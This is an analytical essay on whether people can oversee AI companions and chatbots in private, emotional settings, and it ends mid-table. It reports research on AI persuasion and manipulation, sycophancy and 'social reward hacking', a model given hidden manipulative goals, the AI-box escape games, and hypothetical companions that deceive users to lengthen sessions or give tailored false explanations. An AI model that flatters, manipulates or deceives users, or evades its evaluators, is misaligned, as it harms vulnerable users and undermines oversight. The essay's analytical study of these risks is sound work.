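# Human oversight of AI in intimate settings as the capability gap grows

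## Intimate settings, their overseers and the argument in five premises

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise AI systems and can notice when a system goes wrong and intervene. Laws and research on oversight mostly address professional settings, such as a physician who checks an automated diagnosis or an admissions officer who can overrule a ranking of applicants. But people now also talk with AI systems about loneliness, marriages, illness and grief, usually alone and sometimes over months. No employer or court assigns anyone to supervise these conversations, and often only the person having them sees them.

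Nearly all the AI systems used in intimate settings run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Some companies sell them as companions. Others offer general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and people choose to confide in these. One argument holds that AI systems will become too capable, and too unlike people, for anyone to judge what they do to those who confide in them, and that this will make private relationships with them unsafe. The argument does not rely on the faults of current products. Its five premises depend on what counts as an intimate setting and who counts as an overseer.

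### What counts as an intimate setting

An intimate setting is a private, repeated interaction in which a person discloses personal matters to an AI system or depends on it emotionally. "Private" means that no other person follows the exchange as it happens, though the company behind the system may well keep the text. Researchers who study such use measure similar features. *The Rise of AI Companions*, for example, examined the nature and intensity of people's interactions with simulated characters on Character.AI and how much they disclosed, using a survey of 1,131 users and 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 participants.

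A companion app such as Replika easily fits the definition. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes AI companions as digital personas that simulate social relationships through ongoing, personalised interaction, so repeated interaction is part of the product.

A general chatbot is harder to classify, because people may use the same program to fix a spreadsheet and to talk about a divorce. In *AI Companions*, a report that followed a workshop of researchers and companies, Linthicum and colleagues from Stanford and elsewhere (2026) call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The definition likewise applies to interactions, so one product can host both intimate and non-intimate ones. It also doesn't require affection. A respondent to a survey by Elon University, in the US, described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings but felt no relationship with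 it. Such disclosure counts as intimate even without attachment, but a single question about a rash does not.

Whether a talking toy is in an intimate setting depends mainly on privacy. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes among companions the stuffed animals that Curio sells for children as young as 3, which use a language model to talk. *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), by the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, describes toys that store past interactions and have features that create emotional attachment. Such a toy is barely in an intimate setting when a child uses it at the kitchen table with a parent listening, but it is in one when the child talks to it in bed after lights out. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys in 2026,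 and that the safety filters in two of them became less reliable as conversations went on. A parent who listens only to the first few minutes may therefore hear the toy when its filters are most reliable.

Suppose a care robot reminds a man with dementia to drink, chats with him through the evening and calms him when he wakes at night. He may never disclose anything in the ordinary sense, and he may forget each conversation by morning. He does depend on the robot, though, and the definition covers him as long as repetition means that the interactions recur, whether or not he remembers them. His conversations with it are private only when no nurses or visitors are present. As with the toy, the person who lives with the system probably did not choose it and may be unable to say that anything is wrong.

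### How many people use AI this way

Estimates vary a good deal with the wording of the question. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them use chatbots. Ten percent use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support this way (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

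Elon University's figure is much higher. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which shares its title with the Character.AI study, puts "AI companion users" at 27% of US adults who use the internet. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 people for it in May 2026. But the center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement as well as romantic chat and company when lonely. Half of this group agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. They make up about 13% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's tenth.

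In the United States, most of this probably happens on general chatbots. The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's finding that 44% of adults have used ChatGPT and 3% have used Character.AI. Companion services are still large in absolute terms. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite hundreds of millions of users for Replika, Character.AI, Snapchat's My AI and similar services combined, though such a total can include many people who tried an app once.

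Younger people report more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by the polling company Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* cites surveys by the research institute RAND, in which the share of US adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November. Such use was more common at ages 18 to 21 than at 12 to 17 (The Washington Times, 2026). For the youngest children, there are only figures on buying. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49% of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8 had bought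 an AI toy or were considering one.

Companies count conversations rather than people, so their figures are lower than those from surveys. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a sample of about 639,000 conversations sought personal guidance. Of those, 12% were about relationships, which is under 1% of the whole sample. OpenAI put conversations about relationships, feelings and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT use, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. These figures don't contradict the surveys, because someone who asks ChatGPT for forty recipes and confides in it twice is counted in a survey as a person who confides.

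### Who can oversee these systems, and what they can see

An overseer is a person or a second AI system in a position to notice that an AI system is doing harm and to act on it.

The user sees every word of the conversation and knows the life it is about better than anyone else, but can't see how the company trained the system, what the system tells other people, or what it would have replied if the other spouse had told the story. Some users do notice problems. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users thought their bot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% thought it at times wants to keep them talking. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also found that 20% had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy or dependent. Some of them presumably used the same system whose use they were assessing.

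Relatives and friends see the person but usually not the conversation. They may notice lost sleep or a cancelled dinner. But 39% of companion users have told AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent wrote that they told it how depressed they really were while putting on a smile for friends and family. For the toy and the care robot, the relative is the main overseer, because a small child or a man with dementia can hardly oversee the device.

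Clinicians often learn that patients have personal conversations with AI, but they hear about them from the patient, in summary and after the fact. The American Psychological Association surveyed about 1,200 US psychologists in April 2026, and 77% had heard from patients who use AI for purposes such as emotional support, diagnosis or companionship, as Digital Today reported. Thirty-five percent said patients treated AI as an additional mental health professional.

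The provider, the company that runs the system, has by far the most text. It can compare thousands of conversations and find patterns that no single user could. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. But providers mostly use automated tools to read conversations. For its study of guidance, Anthropic used automated graders to protect privacy, and staff checked only a small subset of conversations, with the users' permission. The company also concedes that transcripts don't show why people asked or what they did afterwards, so it cannot tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

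A conversation monitor is a second AI that reads a conversation and warns the user, or someone else, of manipulation or harm. It can read the whole exchange as it happens, at any hour. It has no information about the user's life beyond what is in the text, unless somebody supplies it.

Regulators are the most distant overseers. They work from complaints, company disclosures, published research and the products themselves, which anyone can buy and test, as the PIRG researchers did with the toys. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for state legislators, says there is still little evidence of general causal links between design features and emotional harm across a population, although evidence of correlation is growing.

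### How approval shapes the system

Human judgement also enters earlier, while the company is still building the model. In preference training, a model writes two or more answers to the same message and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will approve of, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Raters don't see how the advice turns out, so they can prefer a pleasing answer to a more helpful one. This may lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when that is inaccurate or against the user's interests. A related term, social reward hacking, describes a system using social and emotional cues to win ratings, time or disclosure in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations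 with Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships, where the model gets only one side of the story. Models can also do the rating. To reduce sycophancy in relationship guidance, Anthropic had Claude write pairs of answers to invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against a written set of principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor in relationship guidance, though Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training alone explains the drop.

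### When oversight is effective

Overseeing something takes more than being able to see it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions that must all hold for a person to do that reliably. Each can fail while the other three hold.

The overseer must have **causal power**, the ability to change the system or its effects. Suppose a daughter notices that her father's care robot upsets him at night, but only the care home can alter its settings and nobody there answers her, so she can see the harm but can't prevent it. Sterz and colleagues also rule out options that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button.

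**Epistemic access** requires the overseer to know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that reduces it. The knowledge need not be perfect. For example, a man describes a quarrel to a chatbot, which tells him that his wife is manipulating him. He could close the app or ask a friend, but he has no idea that the same chatbot would have agreed with his wife if she had asked.

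**Self-control.** The overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it out. For example, a woman may know that her companion app is making her lose sleep and resolve every evening to stop at midnight, but still talk to it until four. The paper's examples of what can impair self-control include exhaustion, intoxication and work so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it.

The overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An employee of an AI companion company might see that a feature makes lonely users more dependent and have the authority to remove it, but leave it in because it lengthens sessions. The employee's knowledge and power then do not help the users.

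The first three conditions together are roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, so the paper defines an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. In private life, this implies that a user who had no way of knowing what a system was doing would not be to blame for missing it. The paper also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. An effective overseer is one who is effective enough for the context, but the paper doesn't specify how much is enough.

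The account of oversight grew out of high-risk uses at work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that overseers are typically experts in the field or people trained to detect AI failures. A person confiding in a chatbot is seldom either. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the overseer also relies on the system for their own decisions, as a hiring manager might. In an intimate setting, the user is always in that position. They also warn that long stretches of good performance make people stop checking, so months of sensible advice could weaken the user's vigilance before anything goes wrong.

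### The argument

With these terms the argument can take a fairly exact form:

1. AI is outgrowing people in the abilities that matter in close relationships.
2. Beyond some capability gap, people cannot evaluate an AI system.
3. In intimate settings the evaluating falls mainly to the user, whose judgement the relationship itself changes.
4. An interaction between unequal parties is safe only if the weaker party, or someone on their side, can evaluate the stronger.
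5. Verification, interpretability and bounded deployment cannot make up for the loss of that ability.

Therefore oversight of AI in intimate settings becomes unsafe, in the sense that nobody can rely on it to keep the person from harm.

The capability gap is the difference in a given ability between an AI system and whoever oversees it, so its size varies from one ability to another. A chatbot may be much better than its user at recalling what she wrote in March but much worse than her sister at noticing that she has been crying. Premise 1 therefore needs a list of the relevant abilities, presumably including reading emotion, persuading and giving comfort, and a comparison for each. Premise 2 is that overseers lose epistemic access once the gap reaches some unspecified size. Evaluating a system here means telling from the available evidence whether its conduct serves or harms the person,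 well enough to act on the answer.

Premise 3 joins a fact about the setting (hardly anyone else is there) to a claim about psychology (closeness alters judgement). If attachment impairs a user's judgement badly enough, oversight fails even when the system is no cleverer than the user, so the premise could be a problem for oversight without the first two. Within the argument, it means that evaluation fails at a smaller capability gap.

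Premise 4 states a principle about safety, while the other four premises are predictions or descriptions. The principle makes sense only if "safe" means that harm is unlikely for a reason somebody can check. If it meant only that no harm followed, the premise would be false, since a well-behaved system can go unwatched for years and hurt nobody. The words "or someone on their side" allow a parent to stand in for a child, a nurse for a patient, and perhaps a conversation monitor for a user.

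Premise 5 has to rule out verification, interpretability and bounded deployment as ways around the problem. Verification means checking a system's work with methods a weaker judge can use. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. Bounded deployment means restricting a released system to certain users, roles, durations or powers, so that less depends on evaluating it. If any of these works well enough, alone or in combination, the conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4.

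### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion is that oversight "becomes" unsafe, and people who accept it may interpret that word differently. Some may mean that oversight is unsafe now. For that to be true, the capability gap must already be past the critical point for systems in use today, and the available safeguards must be failing. Records of current use can be used to test this claim directly. Someone who holds this view has reason to want companion products taken off the market, or at least kept away from the people most at risk.

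Or they may mean that oversight is unsafe once the capability gap passes some threshold, wherever today's systems stand. Good experience with current chatbots does not refute this conditional claim, because it comes from only one side of the threshold. But the claim gives little guidance until somebody can say which abilities to measure and how near the threshold is. The natural policy is to track the gap and agree in advance on what to do when it reaches a certain size.

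The weakest version is that oversight is unsafe unless someone adds safeguards. This version replaces premise 5 with the claim that a user left alone with a much more capable system is unsafe by default, but that checks, monitors or limits on use could change that. It fits either view about timing, since the safeguards may be missing today or may become necessary only later. The dispute is then about particular safeguards, and whether a person who talks to a machine because no one else listens would accept them.

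## Whether AI is outgrowing people in the abilities that matter in close relationships

Developers mostly measure an AI system's general capability, meaning its skill at tasks such as mathematics, programming and answering expert questions. This has risen quickly. The best models' accuracy on a test of graduate-level science went from 54% to 93% between June 2024 and December 2025 (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But a chatbot's skill at chemistry has little effect on a man who asks it whether to leave his wife. Power in a private conversation comes from conversational capability, meaning the ability to persuade, read emotions, work out what sort of person the other is, remember what they said and keep going without tiring.

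General and conversational capability don't always rise together. xAI's Grok 4 scored 50.7% on a very hard exam that spans many academic subjects, about double the score of an OpenAI model from three months earlier. But when Chen and colleagues tested it against models from three other companies, it was the least persuasive of the four. General progress is therefore weak evidence for premise 1. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than the other conversational abilities.

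### Persuading people

In the AI-box experiments of 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, tried to show that a clever enough AI could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out during a text chat of at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by refusing until time ran out. Two volunteers who had been confident they would refuse let him out. Yudkowsky later reported three more games, played for larger sums of money, of which he won one and lost two.

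The players kept the transcripts private, so nobody else knows what he said or why it worked. Five games with self-selected volunteers can't establish a success rate, and because no AI took part, they aren't evidence about the gap between AI and people. At most, they suggest that some people overestimate how well they can resist a persistent talker.

Controlled experiments with real AI systems came much later. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. Compared with people who debated another person, those who faced GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. (If half would otherwise have moved towards their opponent, this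 increase would raise the share to about 64%.) Without the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison so far, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers used six models from four companies and gave the human persuaders strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the skilled ones.

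| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, returning | About 8 more hours, with coaching on the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
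| The same 43, against an AI held to human speed and length | As above | 0.0 |

The final comparison best explains the others. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Under these limits, it also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether a person or an AI made them. Accuracy hardly mattered, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

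This advantage may not carry over well into private life. An argument about immigration can include 37 claims, but a quarrel with a sister involves few facts that anyone could check. A long list of reasons to stop speaking to her might work in the same way, but the experiments didn't test that. They also matched strangers with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and these are the people a companion app competes with for influence.

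AI's lead extended from opinions to behaviour. In a fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But the sums were small, and about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

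Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, conversations with chatbots raised the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, while a video of under a minute raised it by 13.5 points. The two differed in format as well as persuader, since a conversation takes longer than a video and lets the chatbot answer objections.

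### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models persuade somewhat better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. But the researchers found no reliable trend with size among commercial models, which companies refine in different ways after the initial training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

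Training a chatbot specifically to persuade also makes it more persuasive. The team trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This is much like preference training, but it targets changes in opinion instead of approval. The method added 2.3 points on average to openly available models, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that combining every helpful feature would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A company that wanted a persuasive companion would therefore not need the most capable model available.

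Studies conflict on whether telling a model to argue from facts makes it more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions and found no overall gain. The instructions helped some models slightly but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13. The link between facts and persuasion may depend on the model, even if it is strong on average.

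Results on personal data conflict too. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents only when it had personal information. But in the much larger 2025 study, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies AI advisers that warn users, also found no significant gain when a manipulative model had personality profiles of its 120 targets. The larger study deserves more weight, so knowing someone's age, politics and opening opinion probably adds little to political persuasion. This may not apply to a companion app, which may hold a year of personal disclosures about the subject under discussion.

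### Tests of manipulation

Unlike honest persuasion, manipulation as Google DeepMind researchers define it bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies involving 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, others talked to one given only the hidden goal, and a third group read slanted information cards instead.

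The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though results differed across topics and countries. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that it was least effective on health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so an overseer who counts suspicious phrases in a transcript may not learn which conversations changed somebody's mind. The company has not yet tested the model on deeply held personal beliefs, where King suggests people may be easier to influence.

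Developers also test models for manipulation before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a simulated social media campaign. Anthropic ran it on a variant with less training to refuse harmful requests. The variant's median scores were 29.5 out of 32 for discouraging voters and 28.5 for inflaming social divisions, up from 24 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5. The released versions refused both tasks.

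These scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. That tier also requires a model to build relationships on its own, exploit trust and change someone's beliefs over the long term without their awareness, which is close to what people fear from an AI companion. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the scores were near the test's ceiling and copies of Claude played the targets. That caution seems right, since the choice of simulated people can greatly change the results. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) compares persuasion tests that use simulated people, and one method succeeded in 37% of attempts on one test and in 89% to 100% on three others.

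### Reading emotions and character

Models do better than most people on written tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask, for instance, what the person feels or what would help. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

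People also tend to find AI replies caring. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers to questions on a public medical forum to be empathetic, compared with about 5% of physicians' answers. However, ChatGPT's answers were around four times as long, and the raters were not the patients. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that some of AI's apparent empathy may come from the length and speed of its replies. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but when the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages in another study, participants felt less understood.

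In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Users of companion apps generally know they are talking to AI, and many keep talking to it.

All these tests leave out a lot. Vignettes describe the emotional evidence in words, while a friend often has to interpret a silence or a forced laugh. The tests have a fixed answer key, and a high score does not show that a model can tell when a particular person says she is fine but isn't. Empathy ratings measure the impression a reply makes, which flattery could improve without any better understanding.

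Evidence on personality traits is older and less direct. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell showed that a computer could judge personality from people's Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends could. The correlation with people's own questionnaire answers was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the friends. However, the computer used likes rather than conversation, and an accurate profile gives a system power only if the system can use it. The weak results for personalised persuasion suggest that using a profile is harder than it looks.

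### Memory, stamina and months of conversation

A blogger quoted by Kirk and colleagues, who fell in love with a chatbot, wrote that it "will never get tired". Its replies never slowed, and the blogger talked to it for hours without a break. Human confidants have jobs and need sleep, so even a chatbot that is mediocre at persuasion might gain influence by always being available. Most experiments can't detect this effect. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of what researchers know about how people relate to computers comes from single sessions.

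In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, described their conversations as more intimate and became more willing to take its advice. Memory and profiles made no difference to closeness, though people disclosed slightly more over time to the chatbot with memory. By the end, participants were more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from friends or experts. The study had no comparison group without AI conversations, so some of the change may have had other causes, such as participants growing used to the questions.

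Repeated use could protect people if they learned which advice to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability. Participants discussed five questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the AI's advice 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment in the paper, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Someone who asks an AI whether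 to forgive her father may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and she never learns what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

A system could also learn over months what persuades a particular person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for a persuasive agent that talks with the same user over several years and records the user's current trust, the strategies that have succeeded and the concessions made. The design doesn't show that such a memory would give a system much power over real people. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help to test this. For the study, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. More than 2,600 people had registered, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to talk to an AI.

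The effects of one conversation fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 study, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. No participant returned each evening to discuss the same subject again, as a person with a troubled marriage might.

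A single-session study could greatly understate the influence of an AI companion. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of any shift survives a month. If the shifts simply added up, one conversation a month would eventually keep the person about 17 points from where they began, and one a week would keep them about 52 points away. But by the same arithmetic, daily conversations would move the person more than 300 points, which is impossible, so the shifts must stop adding up at some point.

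It is unknown how much more persuasive AI can become. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that people can be persuaded only so far, however good the persuader. Reading speed may set another limit, since an AI that persuades by making more claims gains nothing from claims that nobody reads. The researchers also doubt that many people would choose to sit through long political arguments outside a paid study. This limit is much weaker in intimate settings, where people come back because they want to.

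### Which gaps are growing

AI has overtaken people in written persuasion within a few years. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and by 2026 they had found it more persuasive than champion debaters. Chen and colleagues report that an older Claude model showed no significant difference from campaign advertisements in an earlier experiment, but that newer models are more persuasive than the advertisements. People are not keeping pace, since about eight hours of coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. But all this evidence concerns strangers discussing public issues, and the gains from larger models alone look modest.

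The evidence shows that AI outperforms people on written tests of emotional understanding, but not how that lead changes as models improve. The idea that a companion's insight into its user's character will keep growing is mostly an assumption, as is the idea that a longer memory will give it more control.

Chatbots have had more stamina than people since the first ones were built, and this gap cannot grow because a program that never tires has no room to improve. People can also become attached to a program that isn't clever. Kirk and colleagues retell the story of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, yet soon after she began typing to it, she asked him to leave the room.

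## What it would mean for a system to be too alien to evaluate

Premise 2 is that beyond some capability gap, people cannot evaluate an AI system. People often believe this because they think such a system would be too alien to judge. But people call a system alien for at least four reasons: nobody knows how it works inside, it does its work better than they could, it uses concepts that no person has, or it hides what it is doing.

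When a widower's companion app mentions the roses his wife planted, he can tell whether the sentence comforted him, even though neither he nor the company can say why the app produced that sentence instead of another. Nearly every reply from a large language model is similarly unexplained.

A chatbot with months of messages to draw on tells a woman that she mostly quarrels with her sister in the week after a visit to their mother. She would never have found the pattern herself, because she doesn't remember the dates of forty quarrels, but she can now check it against her diary.

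It is harder to picture a system whose concepts are foreign to people. Suppose an AI companion groups its user's evenings by some combination of the hour, the length of her sentences and the people she doesn't mention, and this grouping predicts very well when she will take advice. English has no words for these groups. The companion tells her she seems tired, because that is the closest English phrase, and she thinks it means ordinary tiredness.

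Finally, suppose a man asks his AI companion whether it is trying to keep him at home. It says no, but it is, because its training rewarded long sessions. Human swindlers deceive people in the same way with ordinary skills and concepts, so concealment can defeat an overseer even when the capability gap is small or absent. Premise 2 is that the gap itself makes evaluation fail, so the premise depends mainly on superior skill and foreign concepts.

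### Options and explanations beyond human understanding

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would lack the concepts to direct a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than they are in every respect. It would have options that no human could have thought of. Since no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and writes short memoirs by these humans.

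In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because serving the ants never led them to study infection. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and then spear them, but some ants get eaten first. Nobody could explain this to the ants, who have no concept of a farm. In a later memoir, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

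Conitzer writes about instructing such a system, but the argument also applies to evaluating one, since an overseer who has no concept of an option cannot check whether the system is taking it. How far it applies to AI companions depends on what kind of AI is developed. Conitzer assumes superintelligence for the sake of argument and suggests that many researchers have something more modest in mind. AI might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, so that a person with help and effort could still follow it. Conitzer doubts this, partly because quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp. He finds it more realistic that AI will be vastly superior in some abilities and inferior in others. This fits the evidence on conversation better, since AI's lead over elite debaters depended on the speed and length of its replies. Another possibility is an AI that surpasses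 people intellectually but has no access to what being human is like, in which case its user would have essential knowledge that it lacked.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI could not explain itself to people. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. His example is a system that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate but useless, while naming only the top two would leave out 98 facts that also counted, without which the decision might have been different.

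Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. He treats an explanation as lossless compression, because it has to be shorter than the full computation but keep everything relevant. No method can shorten every string this way. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only four of two digits, so at least two of the longer strings would have to share a shorter version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. Some decisions must therefore be impossible to summarize accurately. A system could make only decisions it can explain, but he objects that it would then sometimes pass over the best one.

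The theorem shows that some strings can't be compressed, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's advice about a marriage is one of them. The standard of 100% accuracy is also far too strict for evaluation. Yampolskiy himself points out that people are black boxes too, because they can't say how they recognise a face, and in some experiments they made up reasons for what they had already done. A husband who explains why he forgot an anniversary doesn't list every influence on his brain, but his wife can still judge both him and his explanation. A companion that sometimes gave the second-best advice, because that was the advice it could explain, might also be a good trade-off for its user.

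Yampolskiy's comparison with children is more worrying. An adult asked where babies come from may simplify heavily, or say that a stork brings them. He expects that a superintelligence could likewise tailor false explanations to what a particular listener can understand. A user who asks her AI companion for its reasons might then get whichever explanation she finds most convincing.

### What an evaluator can certify

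Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a more exact account of what evaluators miss, without assuming superintelligence. It starts from the idea that nobody can judge a difference they don't perceive. Let P(s) be what an evaluator perceives when given an input s, such as a message. Two inputs s and t belong to the same cell if P(s) = P(t), meaning the evaluator can't tell them apart. The cells form a partition, so each possible input belongs to exactly one cell. The evaluator's verdict depends only on P(s), so it must be the same for every input in a cell.

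One partition refines another if it separates every pair of inputs the other separates, and perhaps more. Often neither refines the other, because each observer notices something the other misses. Mahran expects this to be the normal case. The join of two partitions represents what the observers can distinguish together. Two inputs share a cell of the join only if both observers confuse them.

Suppose a companion app can send a woman only four kinds of message. Each is warm or cool, and each steers her either towards other people or back to the app. When she reads them one at a time, she notices only the tone. Her sister notices only where a message steers the woman.

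| Message | The user perceives | Her sister perceives | Together they perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, towards other people (supportive) | Warm | Outward | Warm, outward |
| Warm, back to the app (builds dependence) | Warm | Inward | Warm, inward |
| Cool, towards other people | Cool | Outward | Cool, outward |
| Cool, back to the app | Cool | Inward | Cool, inward |

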